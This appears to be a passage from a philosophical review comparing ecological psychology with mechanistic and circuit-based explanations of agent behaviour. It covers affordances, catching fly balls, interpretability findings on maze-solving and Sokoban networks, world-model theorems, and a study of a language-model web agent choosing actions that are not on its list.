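The model also shows that the ratio is nearly constant because people's legs have similar proportions. Someone with unusually short thighs would have a lower limit. The lengths of the leg segments and the height of the step together determine whether the person can climb it, so ecological psychology's best-known example doesn't support the non-determination claim. The dispute about dispositions doesn't change this, because Turvey and Chemero would agree about who can climb the step. Turvey could say that a 70 cm step has a disposition to support anyone whose legs are longer than about 80 cm, and Chemero could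 say that climbability is a relation between the step and each of those people.

### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder has to reach the place where a high ball will come down. The fielder could work out the landing point from the ball's speed and angle and run there, but can also catch the ball without ever knowing where it will land.

Suppose the ball is coming straight towards the fielder, and let α be its angle above the horizontal as the fielder sees it. If we ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes, then for a fielder already standing at the landing point

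tan α = (g / 2v) × t

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the ball's horizontal speed and t is the time since the hit. The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. If it speeds up, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front.

Take a ball that leaves the bat at 20 m/s horizontally and 20 m/s upwards. With g rounded to 10 m/s², it lands 80 m away after four seconds. The table gives tan α for four fielders:

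| Fielder | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Stands at 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stands at 90 m | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Runs from 100 m to 80 m at a steady 5 m/s | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last fielder also sees the tangent rise at a constant rate, and reaches the landing spot at the same time as the ball. So a fielder who runs back when the rise speeds up and forwards when it slows down will end up where the ball lands.

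Golonka and Wilson cite work on interception by Michael McBeath and colleagues as part of the evidence that people guide their movements by optical patterns. Researchers disagree about exactly which quantity fielders keep constant. Walking may work similarly. In *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, Fajen, Warren and colleagues based a model on people walking in virtual reality. In the model, goals attract the walker's heading and obstacles repel it, and the simulated walker gets through clutter without planning a route.

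A neuroscientist who assumed that fielders must calculate a landing point could spend years looking for a calculation that the brain doesn't perform. But something in the fielder has to register the change in the angle and convert it into leg movements, and the optical rule doesn't describe how. The rule also doesn't show that people never predict or plan, only that they could catch a ball without doing so.

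### The case against purely internal explanations

Raja and de Wit argue against what they call intrinsic mechanistic explanations, which explain behaviour only by processes inside the organism, usually in its brain. They focus on how people switch from one affordance to another. A tram passenger, for example, may stand for two stops beside an empty seat and then sit down. Neuroscientists often look for a part of the brain that controls such switches, and in 2010 Vinod Menon and Lucina Uddin proposed the insula. But a meta-analysis by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues that same year found no unique neural signature for switching tasks.

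Raja and de Wit describe the brain, the body and the surroundings as forming a temporary arrangement that suits one task. It survives small disturbances, but a large one makes the whole arrangement reorganise. For example, a blacksmith who drops a hot horseshoe stops hammering and gets out of its way. The insula may register the change and be an important link in the chain of causes, but Raja and de Wit deny that this makes it the cause of the switch.

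Raja and de Wit's most detailed evidence is a 2011 card-sorting experiment by Anastas and colleagues. Young adults had to discover a sorting rule from feedback while equipment recorded their hand positions 60 times a second. The researchers then estimated the Hurst exponent H, which describes how fluctuations grow with the period over which they are measured. Over a period four times as long, the typical fluctuation doubles when H is 0.5 and quadruples when H is 1. H rose sharply and then fell as participants worked out the rule. Raja and de Wit interpret the rise as the old arrangement loosening and the fall as the new one settling. Because the fluctuations look alike on every timescale, they also conclude that no single scale, such as the neural one, controls behaviour.

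That last conclusion goes beyond the data. The experiment shows that discovering a rule affects how the hand moves, which counts against the view that reasoning and movement are entirely separate. But it recorded only hand movements, which might have shown the same rise and fall if a region of the brain had made the switch. Raja and de Wit acknowledge that very few studies have looked for these fluctuations in the brain and in behaviour at the same time.

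Raja and de Wit have begun their own experiment. Participants watch a simulated ball approach a wall and try to press a button as it arrives, within a 140-millisecond window. Once they have learned which balls are too fast for them, they go only for those they can intercept, while a scanner uses infrared light to measure activity near the surface of the brain. Raja and de Wit predict that H will rise in the brain recordings as the balls' speed nears the limit of what a person can intercept. This would show that brain activity becomes less stable near the limit, but that might also happen if the brain controlled the switch.

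Their argument defends the relational claim more convincingly. Even a perfect account of the insula would not explain why the passenger sat down at the third stop if it left out the seat, the length of the journey and the other passengers.

### Ecological information and deep networks

Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, suggest using ecological information to understand deep (many-layered) neural networks, but only those that scientists use as models of the brain. Images vary in colour, shape, lighting and many other ways, and researchers struggle to tell which of these a network uses. Ecological psychology might narrow the possibilities, because a task may depend on a single quantity.

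Their main example is tau, which gives the time until an approaching object makes contact. An object of width S at distance Z takes up a visual angle θ of roughly S/Z. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at the rate Sv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

τ = θ / (dθ/dt) = Z / v

The width cancels out, leaving Z/v, the time until the object arrives. An object 30 m away approaching at 10 m/s will arrive in three seconds, whatever its size or colour. An observer can tell this from the expanding image without knowing the distance or speed.

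Faries and Raja propose choosing training images in which tau is present and then treating the network as a detector of tau, ignoring everything else that varies. They predict that some overall measure of the network's activity will vary with tau, as researchers have found in recordings of brains. They describe the proposal as strictly theoretical so far. As a proof of concept, they cite Tsao and Tsao (2021), who showed mathematically that two patterns in the light reaching an observer are enough to separate objects and track them.

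However, a network trained on images that contain tau may not use it. If every ball in the training set has the same size and speed, the visual angle alone is enough to work out when the ball will arrive, and a network that learned this shortcut would misjudge the arrival time of a larger ball. Faries and Raja reply that a network that models the brain must detect tau because the brain does, according to ecological theory. But this assumes that the network is a good model of the brain, which is what a researcher would want to find out.

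Circuit methods could test whether a network contains the variables that ecological psychology suggests looking for, such as tau. A researcher could find the activations that seem to carry tau, patch in values from a faster approach, and see whether the network's estimate changes as it should. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show that Faries and Raja are too pessimistic when they think that existing methods leave the concrete workings of deep networks completely opaque.

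### Three things the claim could mean

The claim that lower-level facts do not fix behaviour can be obvious, debatable or very radical, depending on which facts it refers to and what "fix" means.

The claim that lower-level facts do not fix behaviour is true if it refers only to facts about the agent. One case of the same agent behaving differently in different surroundings is enough to show this, and Warren's steps and the mazes described earlier both provide one. Mechanists can agree, since a mechanism may have parts outside the body or the network.

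The statement could also be about explanation. Animals and machines with very different insides can stand in the same relation to their environment, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Raja and de Wit distinguish redundancy, where the alternatives use similar parts (walking and crawling both use the legs), from degeneracy, where they use different parts (walking and riding a pogo stick). Golonka and Wilson add that a single ability can have many neural implementations. If fielders whose brains differ in detail all keep the same optical quantity constant, that shared strategy explains what their running has in common, and a list of one fielder's neurons would not.

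This version needs evidence that the relation stays the same while the internals change. The best evidence comes from studies of rhythmic movement. People who swing two limbs at once are steadiest when the limbs move in step, and the same pattern appears when the limbs belong to two people watching each other, or when one limb is simulated on a screen. Warren's study is weaker evidence because it compared legs of different lengths but similar design.

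Whether the relation is the better explanation depends on the question, as with Ross's minimal models. The relation explains why tall and short men refuse steps above the same fraction of their leg length. But if one long-legged man refuses a 50 cm step, the explanation may be a stiff hip.

But multiple realisation doesn't support the claim that lower-level facts do not fix behaviour. That claim requires that a single complete arrangement of agent and surroundings could lead to several behaviours, whereas multiple realisation means that many internal arrangements can lead to the same behaviour. Each fielder's brain and body, together with the ball and the field, may still fix exactly how that fielder runs.

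The radical version, strong emergence, holds that even complete lower-level facts about the agent, the environment and their coupling do not fix behaviour. Supporting it would require two set-ups that were alike in every lower-level respect but differed in what the agent could do or was likely to do.

None of these authors describes such a case. Borowiecki says that Chemero and Stoffregen treat affordances as emergent properties of animal-environment systems, but this may mean only that neither the animal nor the environment has the property by itself. The ratio of a step's height to a person's leg length is emergent in this sense, but the two lengths determine it. Raja and de Wit also say that self-organised behaviour emerges from interactions between components at all scales. They deny that the neural scale controls the others, but all the scales together could still fix what happens.

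Social norms are a more difficult case. Imagine two identical pedestrians on physically identical streets in different countries, only one of which punishes people for crossing on red. One could say that only the street in the country without the punishment affords crossing on red, even though the streets are the same. But the countries also differ in their lower-level facts, because a law depends on what people have written down, what they remember and how the police behave. The example shows that the relevant surroundings can extend far beyond the agent, but not that a complete description of them would leave something out.

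Random choice doesn't support the claim either. Two identical copies of a language-model agent may choose different links if the software picks actions at random, but the lower-level facts still fix the probabilities, and adding a fact about affordances would not explain why the copies differed.

Strong emergence in people seems hard to refute, since nobody can make an exact copy of a person and a street. In simulated agents such as Beer's, there is no behaviour left for strong emergence to explain. A language-model agent's network and harness are also software, so if strong emergence affects what the agent does, it probably does so through something outside the computer, such as a person who replies to the agent.

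### Mechanisms with parts outside the body

Golonka and Wilson agree that behaviour depends on the organism and the environment together, but don't think this is a reason to give up mechanistic explanation. They want explanations to describe mechanisms whose parts include the information in the environment.

Their example is the rhythmic movement of two limbs, which the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation describes. Like Kaplan and Craver, they think this equation only summarises the pattern, and they prefer a model by Geoffrey Bingham:

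ẍ₁ + bẋ₁ + kx₁ = c sin(Φ₂) P

ẍ₂ + bẋ₂ + kx₂ = c sin(Φ₁) P

The left-hand sides describe each limb as a mass on a spring, where x is the limb's position, one dot means velocity, two dots mean acceleration, b is friction and k is stiffness. The right-hand sides drive the limbs to keep them moving, and c sets the strength of the drive. Φ is a limb's phase, or how far it is through its cycle, and each limb responds to the perceived phase of the other. P is the perceptual information, which is +1 when the limbs appear to move in the same direction and −1 when they appear to move in opposite directions. A difference in the limbs' speeds adds noise that makes the direction harder to see.

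The limbs' directions always agree when the limbs move in step (0°) and always differ when they alternate (180°). At 90°, the directions switch between agreeing and differing, with half the time spent in each, so P gives no stable guidance. This matches the abilities of untrained people, who can hold 0° easily, 180° less easily and 90° hardly at all.

Researchers tested the parts separately. Kay and colleagues disturbed a single swinging limb and measured how it recovered. Bingham and colleagues showed people moving dots and asked how steady the coordination looked. The judgements followed the same order, with 0° steadiest and 90° least steady, although the observers weren't moving their limbs. Wilson and Bingham then disrupted the cues one by one. Disrupting relative speed, frequency or position mostly just made judgements noisier, but they couldn't disrupt relative direction without destroying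 the coordination itself. However, a few people relied on relative position, as did everyone who had trained at 90°.

The two models also led to different predictions about learning. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz account treats 0° as a strong attractor, a state that pulls nearby movements towards it, so in 1994 Pier-Giorgio Zanone and Scott Kelso predicted that people would find 30° harder to learn than 150°. Two later studies found the opposite. Bingham's approach can explain this, because people see small differences clearly near 0° and less clearly near 180°. Researchers also used his approach to predict that teaching people to recognise 90° by eye would improve their movements without movement practice, and an experiment confirmed this.

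Wilson (2022), in *Ecological Mechanistic Research and Modelling*, uses this research to answer the objection, raised by Silberstein and Chemero, that strongly interacting parts can't be studied alone. He accepts that a part may behave differently when isolated, so he recommends taking the system apart only as far as necessary and always with the whole task in mind. For example, Kay and colleagues studied a rhythmically moving limb because limbs move rhythmically in the task.

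Wilson also wants models to include what the agent can do. A driver travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, must decelerate at v²/2d, or 5 m/s², to stop in time. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can still stop, but one that can manage only 4 m/s² cannot. Models that track only whether the driver is currently braking hard enough miss this difference. Wilson, following Brett Fajen, thinks they therefore fail to explain much of skilled action.

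Bingham's model shows that a mechanistic explanation can extend into the environment, at least for one laboratory task. Wilson admits that it isn't typical of the field, since most ecological models describe the agent's side only by its attractors. The model also leaves much of the nervous system's role unexplained. It specifies that people perceive relative direction, but not which neurons detect it, and Golonka and Wilson concede that the ecological approach does not yet explain much about the brain. A circuit explanation could fill this gap. The two together would satisfy the relational claim, and they would not require strong emergence because they derive the behaviour from the parts and their coupling.

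### Affordances for agents that read text

Gibson's concept of an affordance needs only an agent with definite abilities, so it can apply to a language-model agent, although ecological psychologists developed their ideas for animals with bodies. The harness provides the abilities. A web page with a file on it affords downloading only to an agent whose harness has a download tool. Some affordances depend on the size of a file relative to the agent's context window. An agent with a window of 200,000 tokens can read a 150,000-token file in one go, while an agent with a window of 100,000 cannot. This limit follows from the definition of a context window, so it isn't a discovery like Warren's. An equivalent of his experiment would test whether agents with different windows change their strategy at the same ratio of file length to window size.

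A more general complaint is that the concept of affordances is circular. Borowiecki points out that ecological psychologists define affordances as possibilities for action and then describe actions as the use of affordances, without defining either independently. This is less of a problem for software agents, because a harness usually contains an explicit list of the actions the agent can take. Researchers can therefore define actions before asking what a web page or a game affords.

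Text also differs from light, whose patterns follow physical laws. A link marked "View this car" may lead to an advertisement, and the button the agent needs may have no label. In *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, Liao and Holz (2025) discuss similar problems with interfaces for people. They argue that direct perception can't explain why people see affordances that don't exist (false affordances), why they miss ones that do (hidden affordances), or how they know that the "save" icon saves a file.

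Liao and Holz propose that people infer affordances from an internal model of the world and never perceive them directly. For each possible action, a person estimates how likely it is to succeed and how valuable its result would be, either by recognising familiar features or by imagining the movement. Experience then corrects these estimates. Liao and Holz support the theory with thought experiments about people, so it is not evidence about language models. But it shows that one can keep the concept of an affordance without accepting Gibson's account of how agents detect affordances.

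Ecological psychologists have a partial reply, because they expect errors where information is missing. In Golonka and Wilson's example, a floor gives no information about how slippery it is before someone steps on it, and people judge this badly. Similarly, a web page doesn't guarantee where a link leads. This could explain why an agent clicks a misleading link, but it doesn't explain why agents usually choose links correctly. They must have learned conventions about labels and page layouts during training, and stored them in their weights. Researchers who study affordances for these agents therefore have a reason to look inside the network as well as at the page.

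Ecological explanations work best when someone has found the quantity that guides behaviour, such as tau or the ratio of step height to leg length. Faries and Raja don't suggest one for text. Until someone does, calling a link an affordance describes what an agent can do with it, but doesn't predict whether the agent will click it.

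## What has been found inside agents that play games and solve mazes

In simple games and mazes, researchers have found internal states that predict an agent's moves many steps ahead, and they have changed the agent's behavior by editing those states. This is the best evidence so far that circuit methods can explain an agent's behavior, not only single predictions.

### Redirecting a maze solver

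In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found that some of the network's channels, which are sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze, track where the cheese is. Replacing these activations with ones recorded in a different maze often redirected the agent to where the cheese had been in that maze.

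The redirection didn't always work. When the borrowed activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Its pursuit of the cheese therefore depended on context, and the agent was also drawn to the top-right corner. An agent that follows the cheese and one that heads for that corner behave alike as long as the cheese is always there.

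Mini and colleagues showed where the network holds information about its goal, but that doesn't explain how a network works out a route. Later studies traced this process in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A good player has to think ahead, because boxes can't be pulled, and one pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible.

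Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a network called DRC plans. Its developers had trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It still behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. But complicated rules of thumb could also produce this behavior, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

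The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might plan by storing two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level was over.

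They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers at a single square. Each probe has only 160 weights (32 for each of the five values), so it can hardly work out a route by itself. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares helped very little, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square.

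The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels the network began forming an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the probes predicted the agent's later moves increasingly well. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement came from computation inside the network.

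To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a direction w for each value, and adding w to the activations g at a square,

g′ = g + w

pushes the network towards representing that value there. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added "never" along the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows how often this happened in 200 levels of each kind, and how often it happened with random vectors of similar size:

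| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Box goes the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most cases, random vectors worked about 30% of the time, with large differences between vectors, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the short route. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

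Over the first 50 million steps of training, the better the probes could read plans from the network, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time to compute.

### How the network builds its plan

A probe can show that a network holds a plan, but not how its weights produce one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of another network with the same design, which they had trained separately. They inspected all 96 of its channels. In 59, which they call path channels, the activations mark the future paths of boxes or the agent. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Eight channels mainly show where the targets, boxes and agent are, and eight more pick out the next move. The researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 21.

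The network updates each square from its own activations and those of nearby squares, using the same small grid of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. Some kernels respond to what the network sees and activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others extend these short pieces of path. Consider a single corridor, and let r(x) be the activation of the "box right" channel at square x. In simplified form, each update changes it by

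w·r(x − 1) + w·r(x + 1) + input(x)

where w is a positive weight. The first term extends a path forwards from a box and the second extends one backwards from a target. If a box and its target are eight squares apart and each end grows by one square per update, the two pieces meet after four updates. Separate kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the network turns only when it can't go straight on.

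The input term is negative at walls, which stops the path there and allows the network to abandon a bad route. If r(x + 1) is negative, the second term lowers r(x), then r(x − 1), and so on back along the path until another branch becomes more active. In one level, the search from the target took the wrong branch at a fork and hit a wall. The negative signal then spread back to the fork, and the search continued along the other branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

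When two routes start from the same square, the channels for their first moves inhibit each other, and soon only the stronger one stays active. Removing the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. When two boxes will cross the same square at different times, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel until the first box has gone.

The network tends to choose short routes, but its path channels don't seem to record a route's length. Instead, a short route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the other routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

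To check how much the path channels matter, the researchers stopped them from carrying information from one step to the next. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels disrupted doesn't fully explain the difference. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time for the channels nearest the output and 86.3% for the box channels, but only 53.2% for the agent's own path channels, partly because these have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. Edits based on probes worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

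Taufeeque and colleagues used the explanation to fix a failure. The network learned on 10 by 10 boards and fails on some larger ones with long, winding routes. Multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.2 allowed it to solve zigzag levels on boards up to 25 by 25, and a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve one on a 40 by 40 board. To run these tests, they had to replace the network's final part, which fits only the original board size, with a small probe that reads off the next move. If researchers could repeat this kind of result in many environments, it would count against the practical claim that current methods miss much of what drives agents' behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels in four other networks with this design, but all of them played Sokoban.

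The network depends partly on the game's response to keep its plan up to date. When the agent moves, the next observation shows it on a new square, and kernels that respond to the agent's position erase the completed move from the plan.

### A language model in a grid world

Unlike a Sokoban network, a language model has no memory layout with a place for every square of the board. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether researchers could still find a map and a plan inside a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text grids with one token per cell. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move.

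The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on grids of 7 by 7 cells and 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15. It made no mistakes when the grid had no internal walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. But adding a key affected the model's moves even when there was no door to open. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key was useless in these grids, so a description of the useful actions available there would not predict this behaviour, but the model's training might.

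Arghal and colleagues looked for a map of the grid inside the model by training probes to predict what each cell contained from activations just before the model began to reason. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of cells correctly on 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network with a hidden layer reached 75.7%. The network was poor at identifying walls, but it placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

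They then asked whether the model acts on this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so they attribute many mistakes to an imprecise map rather than to the lack of a goal. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong moves would look right on a map with random errors. That share could be fairly high, because in an open area two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. In most conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so someone predicting those moves would usually have done at least as well using the real maze as using the decoded map.

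Editing the activations gave weaker results than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice only when they did it in every layer at once, at either the tokens that spell out the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The map can be read from those positions, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses it there.

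After the model reasoned, probe accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were only weakly detectable both before and after reasoning. The best probe predicted five moves in a row correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This may be because the written reasoning already contains the route, so the activations at these positions don't need to encode it, much as GPT-6 Astra's notes stored its position in a puzzle game.

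### Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

The Sokoban network learned how pushes change a box's position without being given a model of the game. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent with sufficiently general abilities must have learned something similar about its environment. They argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting without internal representations.

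The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states that the agent can see, where every state is reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent is given a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

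The proof is a method for recovering P from the agent's choices. Suppose a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.9, as on the slippery floor described earlier, but the researcher doesn't know this. The researcher asks the agent to try the step ten times, returning to the same place each time. The goal lets the agent bet either that at most r of the steps will succeed or that more than r will, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. The chances of winning are:

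| r | At most r succeed | More than r succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

An ideal agent changes its bet between r = 8 and r = 9, so the researcher can conclude that about nine steps in ten succeed. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to win as the better one. This is the case at r = 9, so the agent may switch at 9 or at 10, and the estimate is 0.9 or 1. The researcher needs only the agent's first action for each goal and doesn't have to look inside the network.

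In general, if P̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound on the error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences of subgoals. For an event with probability 0.9 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, the bound is 0.6 at depth 2, which is almost useless, but 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.006 at depth 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. At depth 101 with the same failure rate, the bound for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. A fairly competent agent may therefore have learned very little about unlikely outcomes.

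Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. To reach a particular state on the next move, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover nothing about those probabilities from such an agent.

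The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with a single purpose. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that policies that are optimal for one reward contain only part of the information about their surroundings. The wall follower and Beer's agent are specialists of this kind, so they don't contradict the theorem, and it doesn't show that they must contain a model.

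*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the full state, provided they fail less than half the time. Suppose every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, it can do no better than wander at random, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. But it still needs to know the odds to choose the option more likely to succeed, so an observer can recover those odds. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it no longer needs a model of the underlying world.

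The theorem uses "contain" in a weak sense. An enormous table that lists a first action for every goal would contain a world model, because someone could calculate the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes the model, and that the agent may not use it to plan. An ecological psychologist could accept this and still describe a skilled animal as well attuned to its surroundings, with no inner map. But the theorem does count against Brooks's view as a general account of intelligence, since an agent can't achieve a wide range of long-term goals without learning a lot about how its world works.

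It also requires the agent to have this information before starting, because the first action commits the agent to a bet. Many capable agents instead learn as they go. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did so by keeping notes on a new puzzle game.

The theorem is compatible with the relational claim because it assumes that the agent succeeds in this particular environment, and nobody can tell from the network alone whether it does. A researcher who recovers the environment's probabilities from a general agent's policy therefore can't be sure that they will predict a whole trajectory. If someone changed the surroundings without changing the weights, as in the earlier mazes, the recovered probabilities would no longer hold.

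### Boxes, walls and targets

All these researchers described what they found in terms of the environment. Taufeeque and colleagues named channels after boxes, targets and directions, and checked the labels by predicting each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's later moves. As with the wall follower, a description that left out the environment would be enough to calculate every output, but it wouldn't explain why negative values at some positions help the agent solve levels. They help because those positions are walls, and boxes can't pass through walls. If boxes could, the same kernels would discard good routes, and it would be wrong to call this backtracking from a dead end.

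Mechanists have always explained parts of a system by referring to things outside it. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells in the visual cortex, for example, help to detect edges in the world. So naming a network's channels after boxes doesn't undermine mechanistic explanation. But it does mean that even the best circuit explanation of an agent refers partly to the agent's environment, which is all the relational claim requires.

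In Sokoban, this concession does little to weaken the mechanists' case. The rules fit in a paragraph, and most of the work consisted of studying weights and activations. Researchers can read a plan from the activations and predict where the boxes will go because the game is deterministic, the agent sees the whole board, and the network has learned how pushes move boxes and where walls stop them. These predictions are less reliable if the surroundings change unexpectedly. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during a level, the agent revised its plan, so a prediction based on the original plan would have given the wrong route.

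The environment also guided the search for features. Bush and colleagues had to decide in advance which concepts to probe for. They chose facts about single squares because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, and because the network's memory has a place for each square. They found some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The language model in the grid world was harder to read and much harder to edit, even though it too faced a small grid with fixed rules. On a website, it is much less clear what unit would correspond to a square.

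## Circuit methods tried on a language-model agent on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues tried the standard circuit methods on an agent that carries out tasks on live websites. In about a third of its actions, the agent tried to use something the page didn't offer. The researchers could often predict this mistake and usually correct it, but they couldn't find the mechanism behind it.

### Looking for a search box that isn't there

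The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. It attempted tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites, and could take up to ten actions per task. At each step, the harness gave the model the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of available actions and a record of up to three earlier steps. The model then wrote a one-sentence thought and an action. It was instructed, partly in capital letters, to choose only from the list.

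In 300 runs the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The model tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. A valid first action would have been to click a link called "Shop". In terms of ecological psychology, the model acted on an affordance that the page didn't have. Much more capable models also invent page elements when a harness allows them only a few kinds of action.

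Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens to trace how the mistake develops inside the network. This method converts the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. The later layers settled on general words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in failed steps, and on words that belonged to the page in valid steps. The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model had represented a general action without fitting it to the page.

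Their definition of a failure is broad, however. It covers any action that doesn't match the list, so it would include a correct link copied with one bracket missing. That mistake probably has a different cause from inventing a search box, and a mixture of causes would make any single mechanism harder to find.

### Which components are responsible?

Circuit analysis works best when a few components account for most of a model's behavior. To test whether this was true of the agent, Aghzal and colleagues disturbed one component at a time during valid steps, at the point where the model begins to name a page element. They multiplied the output of each MLP layer by ten and added random noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect on the probability of a valid choice. Some produced invalid actions, but these looked nothing like the model's natural mistakes, which are sensible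 names for things that the page lacks. For example, a disturbance in layer 15 turned one valid name into "VAR-1" followed by a long row of zeros.

These tests are crude. Multiplying a layer's output by ten pushes the activations far outside their normal range, so the resulting gibberish reveals little about what the layer usually does. Adding noise to one head may have little effect if other heads carry the same information, as with the two detectors for lit and wide passages described earlier.

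Aghzal and colleagues then changed groups of components together. Guided by an earlier finding that language models invent facts when their MLP layers outweigh their attention heads, they tried more than 40 combinations. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP layers from 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the failures and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Valid actions are about twice as common as failures, so at these rates the change would repair about 60 failures in the whole dataset and cause about 33 new ones. A combination that also tripled the heads in layer 27 corrected only 5.9% of failures and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

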